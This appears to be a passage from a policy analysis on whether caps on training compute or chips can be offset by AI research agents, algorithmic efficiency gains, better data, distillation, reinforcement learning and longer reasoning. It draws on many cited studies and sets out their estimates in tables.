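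*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a model family, reports that coding models' share of the company's research compute rose a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. Over the same period, the number of tokens that agents processed inside the company grew about 22-fold. OpenAI adds that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

Under a ceiling on training runs, a developer could run as many agents as it liked, because they don't count towards any run. Under a chip limit, agents would compete with experiments for the same machines. It is unclear how much compute they would use, since Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on what laboratories spend on running agents for research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the leading company would use only 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and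 35% for their experiments. If that is about right, agents will add a lot of labour while using a small share of the chips, and experiments will remain the main use of the limited supply.

Agents can also make better use of the chips a laboratory already has. OpenAI says that its largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, made several improvements on its own to how efficiently the company runs its models. Such savings would help a developer under a chip limit by freeing up chips for experiments. They wouldn't help a developer under a ceiling on training runs, because they don't reduce the operations needed to train a model to a given capability.

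According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents could keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in staff or compute only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at roughly 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic engineers said the company's models made them four times as productive, compared with little or no gain when models scored 16 points lower. They think the engineers probably overstated the gain. But they also think the effect of each point has been growing, so the 9%, an average over about a year, may understate the effect of the newest models.

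### Tasks that still hold research back

Agents may speed up some parts of research enormously and leave others as slow as before. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that a training run can't do without. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the efficiency of the whole run, A, is

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If a run consists of two processes that each take 50 units of compute, and agents make one of them a hundred times more efficient, the run takes 50.5 units instead of 100. No further work on that process can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as in making a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains for new model architectures, which take a lot of compute to check. A chip limit makes these checks harder to run, so research would probably shift towards improvements that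 can be tested with little compute.

As the section on input mixes showed, when σ is below 1, any fixed target requires a minimum amount of compute. The same formula sets a maximum speed for research when compute is fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this limit to a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI systems improve AI algorithms without any more hardware. It calculates that, with equal weights on compute and researchers, unlimited researchers could make progress at most 2 times faster if σ is 0.5, about 6 times faster if it is 0.71, 32 times faster if it is 0.83 and about 1,000 times faster if it is 0.91. Economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital in manufacturing are around 0.7, which would put the limit near six times.

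Forethought thinks the true σ for AI research is higher, probably between 0.83 and 1. Most estimates from other industries cover changes over about a year, and longer studies find more substitution, as the energy and cotton cases would suggest. These estimates also compare larger and smaller workforces, whereas AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Researchers can also choose among several routes to a better model, including small experiments and better software around an existing model, so they can switch to whichever needs the least compute. Forethought presents this as a rough research note and puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%.

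Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given capability takes half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that capability on the same chips. A developer with a fixed capability target gets the full benefit because it doesn't need to experiment on ever more capable models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Each task needs the others, with a σ of 0.61 between them. If L is the number of human researchers and α the share of tasks that AI can perform, then even an unlimited amount of AI labour can't raise research effort above

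L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With half of research tasks automated, research effort can reach at most about six times what people could do alone. With 90% automated, the limit is over 360 times. But total effort also can't exceed that of the human researchers plus all the AI researchers that the chips can run. Halving the number of chips halves the number of AI researchers until better efficiency makes up for the loss.

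Tadepalli simulated this model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. With human staff and chips fixed, progress accelerated indefinitely in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Slow growth in efficiency (the work AI does per unit of compute) was more often the obstacle than the share of tasks AI could perform. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and deliberately leaves out the compute for experiments, so it probably understates how hard research would be under a chip limit.

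The historical record gives some support to Forethought's view that experiments needn't be as large as the biggest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute behind leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run fell by between a sixth and a third each year. Yet efficiency kept improving about threefold a year. Either researchers didn't need experiments of that size, or their growing numbers made up for having fewer such experiments, and in both cases research could continue under a moderate cap. A severe chip limit would constrain research more than the conditions of those years did, because the total compute available for experiments was still rising then.

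## Whether efficiency gains work at the scale a cap allows

A developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP can copy any published training method, but the method may save it a smaller share of its compute than it saves a rival training at 10²⁶. If so, the capped developer needs more new methods to make up for the cap than the size of the cut in compute suggests.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure the value of a new training method by its compute-equivalent gain. This is the compute an old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs. If the old method takes 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one takes 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5.

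A single number can describe an efficiency gain only if the gain is the same for large and small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A run of C/f(C) operations with the new method matches a run of C operations with the old one.

Scaling laws show why f can vary. For a given method, pretraining loss falls with compute roughly as

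loss = E + a × C^(−α)

where E is the loss that no amount of training would remove and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. Two methods with the same α have a constant gain between them. If the new method has a higher α, its advantage grows with every increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate an α of 0.067 for the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017, and 0.089 for an early version of the transformer. With those values, the transformer's gain over the LSTM roughly doubles each time the transformer run gets ten times larger.

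A method's benefit can also depend on scale because the method corrects a mistake that hardly matters in small runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models and little for more text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, this correction saves a factor of 1.2 in compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The formula assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, and for most models nobody knows whether they did.

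### What produced the gains from 2012 to 2023

The figure of a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Using published results for more than 200 language models on standard collections of text, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

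For this estimate, Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and token becomes more effective by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the size of the model. Versions they tried that let the slope of the scaling law change over time predicted the results almost as well. So their data can't distinguish a steady stream of new methods from a few methods that became more valuable as runs grew.

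Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network stable. A better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) gave a gain of 1.67, a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and most other changes gave less than 1.2.

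These gains don't multiply. Four changes made since 2017 should together have cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. Including the switch from the LSTM, the total was 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would probably run worse than the original Model T. They then added published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each token. This raised the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

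Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 20 to 30 million parameters. To match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models of 2023, gave this breakdown:

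| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same eleven years of inventions would have cut the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement from ten years of Moore's law.

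The breakdown for 2023 depends on a long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and their largest runs were about ten thousand times smaller than the largest runs of 2023. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the lines fixed to match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes remained the largest part of the total in these tests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic but still thinks scale-dependence partly explains why his own estimate was so high, along with better data.

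#### Progress compared with what?

When a method's efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, with no new methods added after the first model. They calculate that the models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, a growth rate of zero.

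A capped developer already uses transformers, so their advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale, does not help it. Part of the historical efficiency trend came from larger runs getting more out of old inventions, and a cap stops that part immediately.

### Methods that pay off only in large runs

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even make them worse. Its main example of a compute-dependent advance is the transformer. Using figures from the original transformer paper, Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it gave a 20- to 50-fold gain.

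Some of these methods were tested at two model sizes with nanoGPT, a small open program for training models like GPT-2. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up a calculation without changing the number of operations, so it would help under a limit on chips but not under a cap in FLOP. The compute-dependent methods did worse than the baseline on the smaller model and matched it on the larger one.

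Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware can slow progress but can't stop it. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well or worse, but took 30.8 million GPU-hours on better chips, about eleven times as many. The two models also differed in data and hardware.

The DeepSeek example is weaker evidence about very low caps. Josephson (2025), one of the same researchers, notes in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that DeepSeek's most important methods were compute-dependent. They worked in a training run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer under a cap of 10²⁵ could use them in full, and one under the 10²⁴ cap in the MIRI draft treaty would probably get most of the benefit. The example doesn't show how well they would work at 10²².

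Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the field's cumulative gain, and thinks compute-rich laboratories are better placed to find more of them. The forecaster Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

This dispute matters less under a cap on each training run than in a race between laboratories, because a capped developer gains nothing from a method that helps only above the cap.

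### The cost of retraining GPT-2

The falling cost of training a model like GPT-2 seems to be evidence of fast progress at small scale. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a slightly better model in three hours for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, though some of the drop came from cheaper chips.

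Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 700-fold appears to come from Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold gain. METR (2026) explains that Whitfill measured how much faster the same hardware completes the training. That speedup includes gains from methods that get more operations per second out of a chip, such as FlashAttention and storing numbers with less precision. Whitfill and Gundlach both estimate that the number of operations needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years.

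So the 700-fold figure doesn't conflict with a slow rate at small scale, because the two measure different things:

| What fell between 2019 and 2026 | Total | Per year | Which limit it loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar cost | 600-fold | 2.5-fold | a fixed budget |
| Training time on the same hardware | 707-fold | 2.6-fold | a limit on chips |
| Operations, with better data and better use of it | about 300-fold | 2.2-fold | a cap in FLOP |
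| Operations, with the same data | about 30-fold | 1.6-fold | a cap in FLOP |

The last two rows come from Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The tenfold difference between them is a rough guess, because OpenAI never published how many passes it made over the text when training GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the 600-fold fall in cost differently, into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning software to the hardware, and 8 for better data. Only the algorithms and the data would help under a FLOP cap, and together they give a 40-fold gain, or 1.7-fold a year.

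The 30-fold saving comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100s. By METR's count, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Almost all of the speedup came from using fewer operations. Gundlach calculates a gain of 1.6-fold a year by spreading the saving over the seven years since GPT-2, but the contestants achieved it in less than two.

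The contest's speedup suggests that progress at small scale had been slow partly because few people were trying, which is good news for a capped developer. But much of the speedup came from catching up with published work. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries, 3.0 to adapted techniques and only 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. Such a speedup is hard to repeat once a developer has adopted everything that others have published.

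Ideas from the contest have also been used in much larger models, such as the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which use Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented. Other tricks work only in small models, and the gains were slightly larger at 124 million parameters than at 1.5 billion. A developer under a tight cap could still use these small-model tricks, which the leading laboratories have no reason to look for.

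A third measurement agrees with the slower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using each year's published recipe and best-known public text collection, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored them on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. From 2019 to 2025, recipes and data together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, and recipes alone by a factor of 1.24. Patel and Han warn that runs this small miss much of what the newer recipes are for, such as keeping very large runs stable.

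Put together, the estimates rise with the size of the run:

| Size of run | Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.6-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, first version, 2012–2023 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6-fold, including data | Patel and Han, 2019–2025 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 |
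| Models of all sizes, growing over time | 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 |

### What this does to a capped developer

Suppose the gain from a new method is proportional to Tˢ, where T is the size of the training run. If s is zero, the method saves the same fraction of compute at every size. If s is ⅓, roughly the value for the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer, making the run ten times smaller divides the gain by 2.15.

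A developer might need 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods but be allowed only 10²⁵. New methods then make a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as good as one of 10²⁷ used to be, a tenfold gain. If s is zero, the gain is also tenfold at 10²⁵, and the developer closes the gap. If s is ⅓, the gain at 10²⁵ is only 4.6-fold, so the developer still has less than half the effective compute it needs. To reach its target, it has to wait for methods that give about a 22-fold gain at 10²⁶.

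In general, a developer whose compute is cut by a factor c needs methods worth c^(1 + s) at the scale where it would otherwise have trained:

| Compute allowed | Gain needed if s = 0 | Gain needed if s = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 2.5 |
| One tenth | 10 | 22 |
| One hundredth | 100 | 464 |

Deeper caps therefore become more than proportionally harder to offset. If the cost of research rises in proportion to the gain (m = 1 in the earlier cost formula), a tenfold cut in compute multiplies the research bill by 22 instead of 10. There is still no level of compute below which efficiency gains cannot make up the loss, but each lost unit costs more to replace.

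Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that a hard ceiling on training runs would work better than people had thought, and that this weakens the case for banning algorithmic research. For example, if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, the MIRI treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to shrink to a single chip after two and a half years. At 2.1-fold a year this would take nearly four years, and at 1.6-fold about six. The paper adds that the same argument counts against a plan that allows larger runs but tries to stop algorithmic progress, because more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice.

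It is far from clear that s is as high as ⅓ for the methods a developer would find next. Gundlach and colleagues tested the changes made to the transformer between 2017 and 2023 and found that the gains barely depended on scale. Gains from mixture-of-experts designs may depend on scale more than they assumed. Forethought cites studies that put the gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising with compute in both cases. Those two figures are inconsistent, and nobody has published comparable measurements between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, where most of the proposed ceilings lie.

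Recent models, including the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, also suggest that developers can make large gains without larger training runs. Ho notes that capabilities improved during 2025 while training compute grew little. Ho guesses that efficiency, including post-training, now rises about 10-fold a year (range 2- to 50-fold). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate. The experiments on scale-dependence measured pretraining, mostly with methods from before 2024, so they don't rule out such gains. Ho thinks improved data explains the recent gains better than scale-dependent methods do.

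## Whether data, copied outputs and reinforcement learning can replace pretraining compute

A developer under a compute cap can improve its model without waiting for better algorithms. It can train the model on more or better text, train it on a stronger model's answers, or do more reinforcement learning after pretraining.

### More text

The Chinchilla study of 2022 produced a formula for pretraining loss that is still the basic published model. Its original constants fitted the study's own data poorly, so Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). For a model with N parameters that reads D tokens, they got

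loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

More training doesn't reduce the first term in the loss formula. A bigger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text, so 1% more parameters and 1% more text add the same amount of compute. The developer reaches a given loss with the least compute when 1% more of either would lower the loss by the same amount.

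Suppose the target is the lowest loss that 10²⁶ FLOP can buy, which is about 1.880. The table shows other ways to reach the same loss:

| Text (tokens) | Parameters needed | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 trillion or less | no size is enough | – |
| 4.1 trillion | 17 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 8.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 16.4 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 33 trillion | 0.58 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
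| 164 trillion | 0.29 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |

A developer with half the ideal amount of text can still reach the target by using about 26% more compute, but one with a tenth of the compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, can't reach it with any amount of text, because training on more text takes more compute. The lowest loss it can reach is about 1.912, with 310 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens. Halving the model and doubling the text raises the loss slightly, to 1.915.

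A developer short of text can save compute by training on more text. Going from 4.1 to 16.4 trillion tokens reduces the compute needed from 4.3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP. But a compute cap makes such a shortage less likely, because smaller runs need less text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, more than fifty times what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of high-quality data among the things that could hold back capabilities. They also cite the opposite view, from Ho and colleagues, that most algorithmic progress makes each token more useful.

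Developers deliberately train small models on a lot of text, as in the bottom row of the table. Such a model takes more compute to train than a larger one with the same loss, but less to run. A developer that had made this choice could respond to a cap by training a larger model on less text. With the figures in the table, it would need only about a third of the training compute, but the model would take more compute to run. This would work only once, because the developer would then already be using the mix of model size and text that needs the least training compute.

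### Better text

The constants in the formula depend on the text that the Chinchilla researchers used. Better text changes them, so a developer can reach the same loss or test scores with fewer operations.

In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li and colleagues tested many ways of filtering web pages, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of their best selection. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained with 6.6 times as much compute.

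Part of that factor comes from the models' sizes rather than the quality of the text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-efficient for a model that small. By the Chinchilla formula, a larger model could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute. Li and colleagues' model was also smaller than the most efficient size, but it wasted only about half of its compute. Correcting both models for this leaves a factor of roughly 2.5 for the better text. The correction is crude because it assumes that test scores follow loss and that the formula holds for newer text.

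Another method is to have a model rewrite web pages in a clearer form, such as questions and answers. Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, found that this made pretraining about three times faster on a noisy collection of web text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the company DatologyAI reported training up to 7.7 times faster than on ordinary web text, and 2.7 times faster than on a synthetic collection from NVIDIA. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on its text also beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from an older synthetic collection, using about 2.7 times less compute. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in reporting large gains.

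The savings from better text depend on what it replaces. The 7.7-fold saving is relative to unfiltered web text, which leading laboratories stopped using years ago, so a capped laboratory that already trains on good text can't gain that much. The smaller savings from replacing one careful recipe with another are a better guide. Patel and Han's experiments with each year's public recipes, described in the previous section, imply that better text alone cut the compute needed by about 1.27-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would need almost ten years to make up for a tenfold cut in compute. But the experiments were small and used public collections, and laboratories keep their best data secret.

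Generating synthetic text also uses compute. Microsoft's phi-4 used an unusually large amount of synthetic text, written by a stronger model, GPT-4o. Generating it took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. The EU's rules count this kind of compute, but President Biden's executive order did not.

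### Copying a stronger model

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Today, more often, the teacher generates many answers and the student trains on them.

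In an article on companies with little compute, Epoch AI examines the results of training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the outputs of DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, as DeepSeek did. The scores are percentages on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, MATH, an easier collection of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are those used to process each token.

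| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

How much compute copying saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The MATH result is a poor guide to general ability, because the 7-billion-parameter student comes within five points of its teacher on that test but falls more than 20 points short on the other two. The smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised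 in mathematics.

The copying itself takes very little compute. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than GPT-2's whole training run.

But the student needs ordinary pretraining first. Alibaba reported using up to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, so pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took up to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the base model for DeepSeek's R1. The 14-billion-parameter student took at most half of that and scored 10 points lower than R1 on AIME and 12 points lower on GPQA.

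There is less evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open research model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so copying accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests they have several times fewer parameters than the models they copy. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time, but the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Compute doesn't fall in exact proportion to tokens or parameters.

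Epoch AI concludes that copying could bring a developer very close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If "several" means three to six, a developer who needs 10²⁶ FLOP without copying would still need between 1.7 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ with it, which is above a cap of 10²⁵. It would have to cut compute by another factor of two or three, perhaps by training on better text. It would also have to run its own reinforcement learning, because a model trained only on another model's written answers doesn't pick up the full range of that model's reasoning skills.

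Copying a model's outputs requires that someone has already trained that model, the teacher, with the full amount of compute. A capped developer can therefore benefit from copying while other developers are uncapped and the leaders keep selling access, as when a Chinese company queries American models. If every developer in the world is under the same cap, nobody trains a new teacher above it, and copying can't take anyone beyond the models that existed when the cap began.

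A worldwide ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would still leave many existing models that were trained with more compute, some of which are stored on private computers. So a worldwide cap blocks copying outputs only for capability targets above what the best accessible models can already do. If a model has already reached the target, a developer could keep copying its outputs for as long as anyone holds that model.

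A ceiling on each training run has another gap if it ignores the teacher's compute. A developer could train several teachers just under the ceiling, each specialised in a different field, and then train one student on outputs from all of them. The student probably couldn't beat the best teacher in any field, but it could have broader abilities than a single model trained under the ceiling. Keep the Future Human proposes an accounting rule that would close this gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's.

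### Reinforcement learning

Training compute is usually counted by adding the operations in pretraining and post-training, which treats operations in the two stages as equal. Epoch AI and its co-authors at Google DeepMind compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from GPT-4o and then went through reasoning training, a form of post-training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. On the hardest part of GPQA, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest MATH problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. They think the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. With DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pretraining and raised the AIME score from 10% to 71%.

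Kaplan's December 2026 post compares pretraining loss with overall capability for whole series of models. 机器之心 reports these figures, which use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
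| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Within OpenAI's series, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss, as Pachocki proposed, could therefore stop GPT-4.5 but allow o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a finished model can do, but no upper bound.

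A cap on total FLOP has a similar flaw. At Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 15 index points per tenfold increase in compute, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was worth roughly 11 times more compute, and the step to o3 roughly 29 times more. Yet o1 took less than a tenth more FLOP to train than GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer during use, which training compute doesn't include.

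Developers already use the new method that produced these gains, so a capped developer can make up for lost compute only by doing more reinforcement learning than it does now, or by doing it better.

The step from o1 to o3 suggests what more compute buys once the method exists. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. If that refers to the reinforcement learning stage, a tenfold increase there bought 6.5 points, compared with about 15 for a tenfold increase in all training compute. Now take a developer under a fixed total cap that spends 10% of its operations on reinforcement learning, and let it move compute out of pretraining. Using 15 points for each tenfold change in pretraining and 6.5 for reinforcement learning gives:

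| Share for reinforcement learning | Points lost in pretraining | Points gained in reinforcement learning | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 3.1 | +1.5 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.7 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 5.5 | −1.7 |

The best share of the capped compute to give reinforcement learning is about 30%, which recovers 1.5 of the 15 points lost to a tenfold cut. If the cap covered only pretraining, the developer could pretrain up to the cap and add as much reinforcement learning as it liked. Recovering all 15 points would then take about 200 times as much reinforcement learning compute as before. A developer that had been using 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning would need 2 × 10²⁷, twenty times the compute of the run it was trying to replace.

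These numbers come from one pair of models, and the 6.5 points also reflect OpenAI's improved methods and longer reasoning. They illustrate why the first large gains took so little compute. Reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget, so developers could multiply it without giving up much pretraining. Epoch AI and its co-authors wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Once it does, developers can increase it further only by cutting other uses of compute.

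Better methods could still speed up progress, as they did in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began around the time reasoning models appeared.

McCandlish's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer with no limit on its internal research could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

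Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so the largest, such as Fable, may have taken more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods found since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so a model of that level would need about 10²⁶ FLOP today. If that's right, a ceiling of 10²⁶ would barely affect a developer aiming for Fable 5's abilities, while a ceiling of 10²⁵ would allow only a tenth of the compute needed.

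IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has been asking since June for laws on large developers to lower their threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, and that McCandlish wants rules to also take into account a model's actual abilities and the pace of AI-assisted research. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

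### Longer reasoning and better tools

A reasoning model can also do better on a hard problem if it works for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. This moves compute from training to use. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) reviews several such techniques and estimates that developers could cut training compute roughly tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. The estimate predates reasoning models, which were designed to use extra thinking time well.

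Whether longer answers save compute overall under a training cap depends on how often people use the model. Running a model takes about two operations for each parameter and token, so a model with 300 billion active parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Suppose the developer trains with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ and makes up for it by having the model write 30 times as many tokens for each answer. After about 5 billion answers, the extra running compute exceeds the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP saved in training. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would reach that point in five days, while a laboratory that needs a million difficult answers for its own research would stay far below it.

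A cap on training compute alone is weakest against a user who needs a few excellent answers, as someone might when using a model to design a weapon or improve AI algorithms. A limit on chips also covers the compute used to run models, but a few million long answers use only a small part of a large cluster's capacity.

Tools add more ability without any training compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors mention Anthropic's Claude Code, a program that gives Claude models access to files and other software and makes them much better at programming. They also find that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them. They suggest combining compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do, or regulating companies and applications instead of individual models.

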